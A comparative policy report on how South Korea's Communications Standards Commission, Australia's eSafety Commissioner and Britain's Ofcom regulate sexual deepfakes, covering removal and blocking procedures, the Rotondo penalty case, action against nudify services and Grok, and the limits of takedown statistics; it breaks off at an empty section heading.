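# Regulating sexual deepfakes online: South Korea's Communications Standards Commission, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Britain's Ofcom compared

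## What sexual deepfakes are and how a regulator can act against them

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Most makers now use AI. Sexual deepfakes are one form of intimate image abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without consent. Australian law calls this "image-based abuse". In South Korea, the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) reviews individual items and asks for their deletion or blocking. Australia's eSafety Commissioner orders removal and takes offenders to court. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces duties on how platforms run their systems.

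The word "deepfake" also covers non-sexual material. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Regulatory Index* (2025), a comparison by nine national regulators including these three, uses it for any convincing synthetic image, video or recording of someone doing or saying something they never did. Sexual deepfakes often start from an ordinary photograph. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* ("One day I became a deepfake victim"), by ZDNet Korea reporters 김 and 안 (2026), describes a person who learned from a friend that someone had turned their social media pictures into sexual fakes and was sharing them in a Telegram chatroom. Making such a picture takes no skill, because people can use a nudify service, an app or website whose main use is to turn photographs of people into fake nudes.

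The law may not cover AI-made sexual images if no one can show that the people in them are real. A court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nudes on Telegram, because the evidence did not establish that the women in them existed. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) reports a bill that would close this gap by punishing realistic sexual images of invented people too. Making an image and sharing it can also be separate offences. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made one, was already a crime when a ban on creating or requesting one took effect on 6 February 2026.

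### Why removal is hard

Deleting a file removes only one copy, and anyone who has saved it can post it again. The National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response in Seoul, a government-founded body separate from the KCSC, files deletion requests for victims. In 2025 it took down 318,000 images and videos for 10,600 people, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). That averages 30 items a person, though the total also includes hidden-camera footage and genuine intimate pictures. Copies in encrypted apps may be impossible to remove, as they were for one woman whose fakes circulated that way in 2024.

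Hash matching helps find copies of a known image. Software computes a digital fingerprint of the image and compares new uploads with it. A cryptographic fingerprint matches only an identical file, while a perceptual one can still match after resizing or light editing. Neither detects an image that nobody has yet reported, and a nudify service can keep making new fakes from the same photograph, each with a new fingerprint.

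Foreign hosting is the other obstacle. Regulators have more power over companies with staff, assets or business in their country, and many sites that carry sexual deepfakes have none of these in the victim's country. Kim Byung-joon, who leads a KCSC team that tries to stop the spread of such material, told a forum in August 2026 that overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests and that the commission has no practical way to compel them. Jung (2026) explains in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* that the commission then asks Korean internet providers to block access. The original stays online, and people can keep copying it from foreign servers.

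Site operators can also evade a block by changing their web address, whether they host sexual deepfakes or pirated films. The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Blocks Access to 6,000 Illegal K-Content Distribution Sites* reported that, in a campaign against pirated films and web comics, the KCSC blocked about 6,000 sites that it had blocked before and that had changed only their addresses.

### Where a regulator can intervene

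A regulator can act on an individual deepfake, the person who posted it, the platform's systems, the tool that made it, or the network that carries it.

The most direct step a regulator can take is to act against the item itself. The KCSC's main instrument is the correction request, which asks a service or internet provider to delete content or block access to it. The eSafety Commissioner's equivalent, the removal notice, is an order with a deadline. Anyone who ignores it risks a civil penalty, a sum that a court orders a person or company to pay without a criminal conviction.

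Pursuing the person who posted the image may deter others, and it stops someone who would otherwise keep posting. The eSafety Commissioner pursued Anthony Rotondo, who had posted deepfakes of Australian women. But the authorities first have to identify the person. Jung reports that Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58 percent.

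The law can impose a systems duty on a platform, which requires it to assess and reduce risks across its whole service, regardless of what happens to any one image.

A regulator can act before a fake exists by targeting the tools used to make it. Under an industry standard in force since December 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner can act against nudify services, and it did so against one provider in 2025. General-purpose AI is harder to regulate. After users of the social network X made sexual deepfakes with its chatbot Grok, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act generally covers images a chatbot creates without searching the internet only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. If the images are pornographic, the service must check users' ages. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.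 According to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, South Korea's KCSC regulates content on the image generator DALL-E because the public can see it, but does not regulate ChatGPT, which answers each user in private. In Britain or South Korea, a person could therefore commit a crime by making a fake alone with a chatbot, and the online regulator would have little or no power over the tool.

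Blocking access at the network level is a regulator's last resort, and often its only option against foreign sites. It stops users in one country from reaching content that stays online at its source. In August 2026 the Korean commission requested blocks on 64 sites that generate AI pornography or deepfakes, according to Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026). In Britain, Ofcom has to ask a court for such a block. It describes the legal bar as high and does not expect to apply routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

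### One image or the whole platform

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a discussion forum. Under item-by-item removal, she reports it, an official reviews it and decides that it breaks the law, and the forum receives a request or order to take it down. If the same picture appears on another forum, the process has to start again.

A regulator enforcing a systems duty may never see the victim's picture. It checks whether the forum has considered that users might post sexual deepfakes, whether victims can report them easily, and whether moderators act quickly on reports. A forum that fails on these counts can face a fine even if it has already deleted the image.

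Item removal gives the woman depicted a decision about her own picture, but the work grows with every copy. A systems duty can protect people who never complain or do not know that a fake of them exists. However, it gives the woman no ruling on her own case, and Ofcom warns that its investigations typically take months.

In practice the two overlap. Korean law requires large platforms to automatically restrict content that matches fingerprints the commission supplies, so one review can deal with many copies. But Meta restricts matching items only within the country, according to *South Korea*, its page on legal restrictions there. Australia deliberately combines complaints with industry codes, and is leaning further towards regulating systems. In April 2026 its government accepted a recommendation to add a "digital duty of care", which would require services to take reasonable steps to prevent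 harm. The timing of draft legislation was unclear, according to *Review of the Online Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

### The three regulators

The KCSC is a statutory body established in 2008. Its nine members serve three-year terms; the president appoints three, the speaker of the National Assembly recommends three, and an Assembly committee recommends the other three, as DigitalToday reports. The commission oversees broadcast content and illegal material online, and handles defamation and invasion of privacy. A standing sub-commission deals with digital sex crimes. Members of the public can petition the commission about particular content, so a victim can report a specific image.

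South Korea has recently reorganised this body, whose Korean name is now 방송미디어통신심의위원회. In the same restructuring, a separate government regulator relaunched on 1 October 2025 (MLex, *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission*, 2025). Ko Kwang-heon, who chairs the renamed commission, began his term as a member on 29 December 2025. The chair used to have civilian status and is now a political appointee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Approves Appointment of Ko Kwangheon as BMCRC Chairperson*. The commission's English name is unsettled. That headline uses "BMCRC", Meta writes "Korea Media Communications Standards Commission", and DigitalToday has used "Broadcast Media Communications Deliberation Commission". The eSafety Commissioner's *The Global Online Safety Regulators Network* still lists it under its old name, and most English-language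 reports still write KCSC.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner is an independent statutory office, and the title refers to both the agency and the official. The responsible minister appoints the commissioner. The office's remit is narrower than the Korean commission's because it excludes broadcasting, but its online safety work ranges from the bullying of children to terrorist material and the minimum age for social media accounts. Victims of image-based abuse can complain to the commissioner about a specific image through a dedicated scheme.

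Ofcom is also an independent statutory authority. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and other non-executive members of its board. It is responsible for broadcasting, telecommunications, post and the radio spectrum, and gained online safety duties on this scale only with the Online Safety Act 2023. It does not order the removal of an individual person's image. It advises adult victims to report the material to the platform and contact the Revenge Porn Helpline for support.

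### Five questions, and figures that do not match

To show how much these differences matter, this report compares the regulators on five points: what each can order and whom it can punish, how fast it acts, what it can do about services based abroad, what protects lawful expression from mistaken or self-interested decisions, and how much material is taken down or kept from being posted.

The question about expression is practical, because a complaints channel that serves victims can also be used for other purposes, particularly in a body that also rules on journalism. Freedom House's *South Korea* records a whistleblower's 2023 allegation that Ryu Hee-rim, then chair of the KCSC, had enlisted relatives and acquaintances to file petitions against Newstapa, a news outlet that had covered a corruption scandal involving the president.

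The question about results is the hardest to answer because the regulators' statistics measure different things. Even within one country, counts of videos and counts of crimes differ widely. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the KCSC received 23,109 deepfake videos for review in 2024, the year of the Telegram chatroom scandal. Jung cites 550 reported deepfake sex crimes for the same year. That is about 42 videos for every reported crime, and neither figure measures how many videos were taken down.

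The word "removed" is no clearer, because it can cover both blocking and deletion. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) reports that Korean service providers blocked 161,569 sites or pages and deleted 34,512 in 2020, mainly on the KCSC's orders, across all kinds of online content. Counting both as removals would give a total of nearly 200,000, of which more than four-fifths were blocks.

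An invented case shows how much the methods can differ. On 1 March someone posts one fake image, and copies soon appear at ten web addresses, four on a large platform that cooperates with the regulator and six on a foreign site that ignores it. The victim finds them and files a single complaint on 6 March. The regulator decides the case on 8 March and sends notices on 9 March. The platform deletes its four copies on 10 March, and internet providers block the other six on 12 March.

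| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Victims helped | 1 |
| Complaints handled | 1 |
| Addresses deleted or blocked | 10 |
| Addresses deleted | 4 |
| Images gone from the internet | 0 |

The measured response time also depends on the starting point. The platform took nine days counting from the posting, four from the victim's report, two from the decision and one from the notice. A regulator could truthfully advertise removal within a day, even though the picture was up for nine days and is still available outside the country.

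If the foreign site then moves its six pages to new addresses and the regulator has those blocked too, the tally of addresses rises to 16, although there is still only one image and one victim. A regulator that enforces only systems duties might record nothing, or a single investigation of the platform months later.

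## South Korea: reviewing items and asking for their removal

Article 21 of the act that established the KCSC authorizes it to issue correction requests, and an enforcement decree supplies the details. CYRILLA, an online archive of digital rights law, has an English text of the decree from 2018, titled *Enforcement Decree of the Act on the Establishment and Operation*. In a correction request, the KCSC can ask a service to delete or block material, suspend or end a user's access, or label material as harmful to minors.

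### From report to decision

A victim can apply to the KCSC directly or get help from the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response. 김 and 안 advise victims to save the web address, a picture of the page and any related messages. KCSC staff work in shifts to take reports around the clock. They first ask the site's operator to delete the material. If the operator does nothing, they refer the item to the sub-commission on digital sex crimes, which decides whether to issue a correction request.

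Many items never reach that stage because operators act on them voluntarily. Operators did so for 18,643 items in the first half of 2026, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to 박 (2026), *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* ("33,869 digital sex crime items deleted or blocked in the first half of this year alone").

The KCSC also looks for material itself. The most common sexual deepfakes it acted on in that half-year showed Korean entertainers such as pop idols. In June 2026, two ministries and the Korea Media Communications Commission, a government regulator separate from the KCSC, agreed to run suspect content through AI detection models before the deletion and blocking procedures begin (홍, 2026, *방미통위·행안부·성평등부, AI로 딥페이크 범죄 대응* ["Three agencies to tackle deepfake crime with AI"]).

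For digital sex crimes, the sub-commission can use electronic review, in which members vote online instead of waiting for a meeting. Kim Byung-joon, the KCSC team leader who spoke at the August 2026 forum, said that the commission completes its review and arranges a block within 24 hours of learning about an item. His account appears in Pressian's *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (2026) ("The response to digital sex crime should go beyond blocking and focus on victims' recovery").

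South Korea is extending fast review to other illegal material. A law in force since 19 February 2026 set up quicker procedures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Expedited content takedown procedures for illegal information*. In August the KCSC announced a dedicated unit for electronic review of digital sex crimes, drugs and gambling, as ZDNet Korea's *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 ‘전자심의’ 전담 조직 만든다* (2026) ("KCSC to create electronic review unit for digital sex crimes, drugs and gambling") reports.

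### When a company refuses

A company that receives a correction request must report back to the KCSC at once, according to the decree's text in CYRILLA. Ignoring the request carries no penalty in itself, but the KCSC can ask the government regulator to intervene. Under Article 44-7 of the Network Act, the main Korean law on online services, that regulator can order the company to restrict illegal content. Disobeying such an order is a crime, so a Korean company has good reason to comply with the KCSC's request.

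For content on a foreign server, the request goes to Korean internet providers instead. A March 2016 request went to nine recipients, including KT, SK Broadband, LG Uplus and a government data centre, each of which was to block the address on its own network. Since 2019 Korean providers have also been able to block encrypted sites, by reading the site name that a browser usually sends unencrypted when it opens a secure connection. A virtual private network gets around this block by routing traffic through a server elsewhere, which hides the site name from the provider.

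### Telegram in September 2024

The procedure's best-known test came after Koreans discovered many Telegram chatrooms where users appeared to be making and sharing sexual deepfakes of Korean women. Police opened a preliminary inquiry into whether Telegram had abetted the crimes, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram apologizes for handling of deepfake porn content in Korea*.

On Sunday 1 September 2024 the KCSC asked Telegram to delete 25 videos and marked the request as urgent. On Tuesday it announced that Telegram's East Asian representative had confirmed the deletion by email. Kim reports in *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request* that the company apologised for misunderstandings and gave the commission a dedicated email address. The two days exclude any time the videos were online before the request.

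The KCSC had already been sending Telegram requests since 2019, and by the commission's own account Telegram had carried them out. But Telegram never replied, so staff had to check by hand whether each item had gone. Telegram said it had learned of Korea's difficulties only from the press. The improvement in September was largely in communication.

The KCSC and Telegram met on 27 September. Telegram promised a zero-tolerance policy, regular working meetings and a hotline, and said it would also remove material on drugs, gambling and prostitution at the KCSC's request. It had removed 148 items of sexual exploitation material between 3 and 25 September, according to The Korea Times (2024). The KCSC received 23,109 deepfake videos for review that year across all services, so the 148 items would be less than one percent of the annual caseload even if all of them were deepfakes.

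The Korea Communications Commission, a different body that was the government regulator at the time, secured the youth protection officer. It contacted Telegram about illegal content on 7 November and announced on 19 November that the company had complied and appointed an officer. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Communications Commission investigation into distribution of deepfake sexual abuse materials* gives both dates. The Network Act has an article on designating such officers, in the translation published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI).

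It is hard to say how much the KCSC's powers influenced Telegram's response. The company also faced a police inquiry in Seoul, and French police had arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, about a week before the KCSC asked it to remove the 25 videos. A smaller service with no public reputation to protect would have been under much less pressure.

### Sites and services abroad

Cho Soon-ae, a team leader at the National Center, told the August 2026 forum that the center had collected a list of 26,658 sites while helping victims, and that 95.5 percent of them ran on foreign servers. She said deletion was practically impossible without a system for acting across borders. Kim Byung-joon admitted at the same event that the KCSC cannot compel overseas sites to comply. This is a problem of enforcement more than of jurisdiction, because the Network Act already covers acts committed abroad that affect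 users in Korea.

In August 2026, the KCSC ordered 64 AI generation sites blocked. Its staff found them through targeted monitoring, as Edaily reports, so the commission did not have to wait for victims to complain. All 64 were overseas, according to the OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

Blocking is also incomplete. Four days before the announcement about the 64 sites, the government acknowledged that people in Korea could still open 3,832 illegal sites, according to 송 (2026), in *[종합] 불법사이트 3832개 국내서 버젓이 접속…정부, 20명 전담수사팀 가동* ("3,832 illegal sites openly accessible in Korea; government to launch 20-strong investigation team"). The government said it would shift its emphasis from deleting individual items to disabling sites. The plan includes a special investigation team and AI that tracks blocked sites when they reappear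 under new addresses. A month later ZDNet Korea reported that the number of sites carrying illegal sexual exploitation material had fallen by 29 percent, 32 operators had been arrested and 2.7 billion won had been recovered. Arresting an operator can close a site for everyone, whereas a Korean block only restricts access from Korea.

Police also depend on foreign companies, and Jung reports that they got answers to only about 15,466 of their 26,697 data requests. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, wants liaison offices in the countries where the main platforms are based. He also wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023, but the country has not done so.

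Many offenders, however, are within easy reach of Korean law. In a 2025 crackdown, police detected 1,553 deepfake offences, 35.2 percent of the cybersex crimes they found. About half of the 3,557 people they caught for cybersex crimes were teenagers, and more than 90 percent of the deepfake suspects were in their teens or twenties. Cho said many of the young suspects had not realised they were committing a serious offence.

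He also pointed to a recent Supreme Court ruling that narrows the available charges. The court held that a child's face on an adult's body does not count as child sexual exploitation material. Making child sexual exploitation material can bring a life sentence. The maximum penalty under the law on fabricated sexual videos is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won.

### Ten months without reviews

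The KCSC can meet the promise of a decision within 24 hours only if it has members to make one. Kim Byung-joon told the forum that a ten-month gap after the previous members' terms expired had left 69,000 digital sex crime items unprocessed. He said that staff had listened to victims' suffering but could do nothing for them.

The gap included September 2025, when Pressian reported that the commission could not hold reviews after its chair, Ryu Hee-rim, resigned. By then, reports of digital sex crimes had passed the previous year's total. The commission was deciding cases again by June 2026. A victim who complained at the start of the gap could have waited about 300 days for a decision that normally takes one day.

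The KCSC had faced the same problem in 2021, when new members should have taken office at the end of January but politicians were slow to nominate them. About 70,000 reviews of online content piled up, and the KCSC apologised publicly to victims of digital sex crimes, according to Cha, in *'Controversy Over the Delayed Launch of the 5th Term'*. Because the president and the National Assembly fill the commission's seats, a political dispute over nominations stops all its decisions, including urgent ones about intimate images, and a faster voting system does not prevent this.

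### What the caseload figures count

The Korea Herald reports how many deepfake videos the KCSC received for review each year.

| Period | Deepfake videos submitted for review |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

The total, which counts submissions rather than removals, grew twelvefold from 2021 to 2024. At the pace of the first eight months, it would reach about 26,000 for all of 2026, a record.

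The fall of almost a third in 2025 is weak evidence that the problem had eased, because the KCSC could not review anything for months of that year. 김 and 안 report that the number of cases of sexually altered images recorded by the National Center rose from 1,384 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2025. More than nine in ten of the victims were in their teens or twenties.

Correction requests are closer to a measure of results. The KCSC issued 33,869 requests for all digital sex crimes in the first half of 2026, of which about 15,200 concerned deepfakes. (박 gives 16,179 for deepfakes, but 15,179 fits the stated share of 44.8 percent of the total.) By October the number for deepfakes had reached 19,197.

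Dividing requests by submissions does not give a success rate. If submissions arrived evenly, about 13,000 reached the KCSC in the first half of 2026, fewer than the requests it issued in that period, so some requests were probably for items left over from 2025. A request also does not guarantee that the material was removed. The totals combine deletions with blocks, and blocks probably make up most of them because so much of the material is on foreign servers.

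Naver, Google, Kakao, Meta and other large platforms separately reported deleting or blocking about 141,000 items in 2025, down 22.2 percent, according to Edaily's Kim (2026). The count includes both sexual deepfakes and genuine footage. The government attributed the decline to the companies' systems for stopping uploads. That may be right, but the months in which the KCSC sent no requests could also have lowered the number.

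Campaigners question whether such totals are the right measure. Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, told the forum that governments had spent ten years announcing how much they deleted, while victims' cases remained unresolved and nobody could identify the offenders. Heo Min-sook of the National Assembly Research Service proposed measuring how soon victims return to their normal lives.

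### Political speech and the right to appeal

The KCSC uses correction requests for many kinds of content, so the power worries even people who have no objection to removing sexual deepfakes. The Constitutional Court upheld this power in February 2012, in a case that began with a blogger's posts about cement made from industrial waste. The judges treated a correction request, despite its name, as an official act that people can challenge in court. They found the limit on speech proportionate, in part because ignoring a request brings no direct penalty. The lack of a direct penalty also leaves the KCSC with little leverage over foreign sites.

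Critics dispute that the safeguards are adequate. Frank La Rue, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned in a 2011 report that too little was in place to stop the KCSC from censoring online criticism of the government. Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, has long argued that an administrative body should not decide which speech is lawful.

In February 2024, weeks before a parliamentary election, the KCSC sought to block copies of a short video at the request of the police. In the video, President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to denounce his own government as corrupt and incompetent. Someone had re-edited a genuine campaign speech, and the clip's original title described it as imagined. The commission defended its decision by saying the video could cause social disorder, while critics called the video satire.

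A sexual deepfake and the Yoon video are both manipulated images of a real person, but the legal tests differ greatly. For a sexual deepfake, the commission has to establish that the image is sexual and that the person did not consent. The test for the Yoon video is "social disorder", which requires commission members chosen by politicians to predict how the public will react.

The commission still rules on contested speech under its new name and leadership. On 18 June 2026 it asked for four social media accounts to be closed or blocked because they had mocked the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Edaily's *“위안부는 사기극” 9000건 유포…방미심위, 혐오 SNS 계정 4곳 퇴출* (2026) ("KCSC expels four hate accounts that spread 9,000 posts") puts the number of posts at 9,000. Closing an account goes further than deleting a post because it also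 removes anything lawful the user has published there.

In July 2025 police referred Ryu Hee-rim to prosecutors over an allegation that he had arranged for people close to him to file petitions through the complaints channel. They suspected him of breaking conflict-of-interest law but did not pursue a charge of obstructing business, according to Financial News' *Police Forward Former Broadcasting Commission Chair Ryu Hee-rim to Prosecution* (2025).

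Anyone who disagrees with a correction request can object to the KCSC, which made the decision and must consider the objection within 15 days. The decree does not allow a second objection, so the only remaining way to challenge the decision is a lawsuit. The objection must quote the reference number of the written request, which the person who published the content may never have received.

Martyn Williams, a British journalist living in the United States, sued the KCSC. Its March 2016 request to nine network operators had included his website, North Korea Tech, which it wanted blocked on national security grounds. On 21 April 2017, almost 13 months after the request, the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the part that concerned his site and ordered the commission to pay the costs.

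## Australia: binding removal notices, court penalties and new powers over nudify services

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted an intimate image to take it down, and can go to court if they refuse. These powers come from the image-based abuse scheme in the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. The commissioner's office, usually called eSafety, has since begun acting against nudify services that make such images.

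### From complaint to removal notice

The person shown in an image can complain to eSafety or authorise someone else to do so. Complainants who do not know who posted the image only have to say so. The scheme covers any image that "appears to depict" a person undressed or in a sexual act, so it covers deepfakes as well as genuine photographs. The Federal Court of Australia explained these rules in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), which the commissioner described as the first civil penalty case under the Act.

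Before issuing a removal notice, the commissioner must be satisfied that the person depicted did not consent. No court or panel has to approve the notice, and the commissioner can delegate the decision to staff. Empty board seats therefore cannot stop the process in Australia, though they have twice done so in South Korea. The recipient has 24 hours to comply unless the commissioner allows longer. Platforms previously had 48 hours, according to eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse*.

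Posting an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, breaches the Act even if eSafety has not sent a notice. The maximum penalty for an individual is 500 penalty units, which came to A$137,500 in early 2023. The government raises the dollar value of a unit from time to time. Ignoring a removal notice carries the same maximum, and each further day of refusal is a separate breach.

In court, the commissioner has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. A person who posted the material and claims that the victim consented must produce some evidence of that consent.

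The prohibition on posting applies if either the poster or the person depicted ordinarily lives in Australia. Someone in Manila who posts a fake of a woman who lives in Sydney therefore breaks Australian law.

### The Rotondo case

Anthony Rotondo made deepfakes by uploading pictures of women he found online to a webpage that generated naked or semi-naked images. Between November 2022 and May 2023 he posted 12 deepfakes of six Australian women, all public figures, on MrDeepFakes, a site that people anywhere could view. One woman wrote in her complaint that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency", although the video was clearly fake.

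On 5 May 2023, when six of the images were online, eSafety emailed Rotondo a removal notice for two of them. It also sent a remedial direction ordering him to delete his own copies of images of those two women and to post no more of them. He replied that evening that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". He posted six more images that month, and later admitted that he had posted some of them in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. eSafety then sent him two infringement notices of A$3,300 each, which he did not pay.

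Rotondo was wrong about the law, because his victims lived in Australia. But he apparently lived in the Philippines, and he faced no consequences until he came to Australia on holiday. Police told eSafety that he had landed in Brisbane on 10 October. The commissioner started proceedings on 19 October, and the next day a judge ordered Rotondo to take down nine images and keep the court papers confidential.

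He responded by emailing the papers, including the women's names, to eSafety and 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to media outlets. He attached more deepfakes. On 27 October another judge ordered a warrant for his arrest for contempt of court, but Queensland police arrested him that day on unrelated charges.

From about 3 November Rotondo, by then in custody, gave eSafety his login details so that its investigators could remove the images. He also admitted the contempt, and in December Justice Derrington fined him A$25,000 (*eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2023).

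On 26 September 2025, Justice Longbottom imposed the main penalty, ordering Rotondo to pay A$343,500 plus the commissioner's costs. The penalty included A$35,000 for each image posted after the notice and between A$15,000 and A$18,500 for each earlier one. The commissioner had asked for A$400,000 to A$450,000. The theoretical maximum exceeded A$54 million, mostly because Rotondo had ignored the orders for 175 days. He told the court he had no money. Any money he pays goes to the government rather than to the women.

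### Speed and reach

Counting from the dates in the two judgments, the stages took this long:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| First image posted to removal notice | 171 |
| Legal deadline for complying with the notice | 1 |
| Removal notice to Rotondo's cooperation | 182 |
| Start of court case to his cooperation | 15 |
| Start of court case to penalty | 708 |

The first two images stayed online for almost a year, more than half of it after eSafety had ordered their removal within 24 hours. Justice Longbottom accepted that the images would probably never have come down without Rotondo's cooperation. Justice Derrington doubted that he would have helped if he had been free and in another country. Rotondo had not complied after the removal notice, the infringement notices or the court's first order, and he cooperated only after a week in custody on charges unrelated to the deepfakes.

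The judgments mention notices to Rotondo but none to MrDeepFakes, which has since shut down. A notice to a large platform with staff in Australia would probably have worked faster. But action against the poster has one advantage, because deleting the original upload removes it for viewers everywhere.

The penalty may also deter other people. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, testified that people are less likely to commit image-based abuse if they know that it is unlawful and expect punishment. In *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* (2025), she called the case a sign that regulators can challenge "the seeming inevitability of this abuse". But deterrence depends on offenders believing that they will be caught, and Rotondo might have avoided punishment if he had not taken a holiday in Queensland.

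### Action against nudify services

eSafety's first target among nudify services was a British company running three of the most popular ones, which drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. According to eSafety, it advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option, and the services had featured in cases involving Australian school students. eSafety sent the company a formal warning in September 2025 for failing to prevent the creation of child sexual exploitation material. The company blocked Australian users by 27 November, the date in Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner closed investigation into technology company*.

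The services later returned under a new owner, this time with age checks. Age checks became the standard remedy after 9 March 2026, when new industry codes began requiring AI services to keep children away from sexually explicit material. In May, eSafety ordered an Argentina-based nudify service to comply within 14 days. The company had ignored earlier approaches (eSafety, 2026) and was drawing nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month by March. After the order, it withdrew from Australia along with two associated services. eSafety issued another order in early June, and the company that received it promised to comply.

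The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that by October, eight of the most widely used services had either withdrawn or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards. That is a better record against foreign companies than the Rotondo case suggests. The threat of a penalty of up to A$49.5 million may have helped, although it would be hard to collect from a company in Argentina. eSafety can also order search engines to stop listing a service, so the operator could lose customers wherever it is based.

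But these actions protect children more than adults. Under the codes, a nudify service can comply by checking that its users are over 18, and an adult who passes the check may still be able to make a fake nude of a colleague. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has said age checks are no "silver bullet" and that regulators should keep adding obstacles.

Withdrawal is also limited to Australia. The landing pages of the three services that left in mid-2026 remained visible, with blurred content and no way to log in, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. The services planned to return once they had age checks. eSafety does not name nudify services because it wants to avoid advertising them, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether they have stayed away.

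eSafety has also gone after the supply of AI models. After it warned Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, that Australians were using some of them to make child sexual exploitation material, the company changed its terms. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risks of the models they upload.

### Grok

In early January 2026, reports to eSafety of sexualised images made with Grok rose from almost none to several in about two weeks. eSafety wrote to X asking what safeguards it had, and said it would issue removal notices for images that met the legal tests. A spokesperson said that none of the first reports of possible child sexual exploitation material had met the threshold for a notice.

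Ofcom, which was about to open its own investigation, emailed Inman Grant about Grok on 9 January. In her reply, released in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026), she suggested that the two regulators compare notes.

By the middle of the month eSafety had two investigations open, one into child sexual abuse material hosted on X and the other into whether Grok had broken the industry standard that requires AI services to prevent people from generating such material. Rintoul reports in *Australia's internet regulator launches second probe into X* that Inman Grant said eSafety was also having intimate images of adults removed. Neither investigation was about images of adults, so most of the women whose pictures users had altered had to rely on the complaints scheme.

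### The Digital Duty of Care Act

The government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate a digital duty of care. It introduced a bill in October 2026, and Parliament passed it on 25 November, after the government secured the Senate votes it needed through a deal with the Greens. Parts of the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 took effect within days, but the duty of care itself does not start for a year.

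The commissioner can already issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The new rules also speed up the removal of online abuse and raise penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices. Under the September draft of the law, notices about nudify services would go to app stores and search engines. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, said the app stores and search engines would have to remove the services.

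Unlike the age-check codes, the new test depends on what a service is mainly for, so checking users' ages should no longer protect a nudify service from a notice. But the word "predominantly" excludes general-purpose tools such as Grok, which can produce fake nudes but which most people use for other things.

The duty of care is broader and will cover AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). Platforms will have to find and reduce the risks of harmful content and write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). The duty will replace the current industry codes (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026), but until then eSafety needs those codes for its cases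 against AI services.

The Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5 percent of a company's global revenue. Five percent exceeds A$109 million only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so the change matters for Meta or Google but hardly at all for a nudify service.

The Act also gives Australians new powers to seek damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). That could matter to victims because civil penalties like Rotondo's go to the government.

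### How much comes down

eSafety received more than 7,270 reports of image-based abuse in 2023–24. The total includes genuine images as well as deepfakes, and it counts complaints, not images or victims.

eSafety said in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* that it had removed more than 85 percent of image-based abuse material in 2024–25. Elsewhere it has claimed a success rate of "up to 98 per cent". In neither statement did eSafety say how many items were involved or how long removal took. Rotondo's first two images could count as successes even though they were online for almost a year.

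Under the 2021 Act, material counts as removed from a service once no user in Australia can reach it there, so a platform can comply with a notice by blocking Australian users. As with the Korean totals, even when the removal rate is high, the images may still be online.

Complaints also miss much of the abuse. According to the government's explanatory memorandum for the 2021 law, which Justice Longbottom quoted, image-based abuse affected 11 percent of Australian adults, or more than two million people. That survey figure probably covers several years, and most of the images would have been real. In October 2026, eSafety said it had helped set up a reporting system in schools, where teenage boys were increasingly making deepfakes of girls from publicly available photos.

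### Review and free expression

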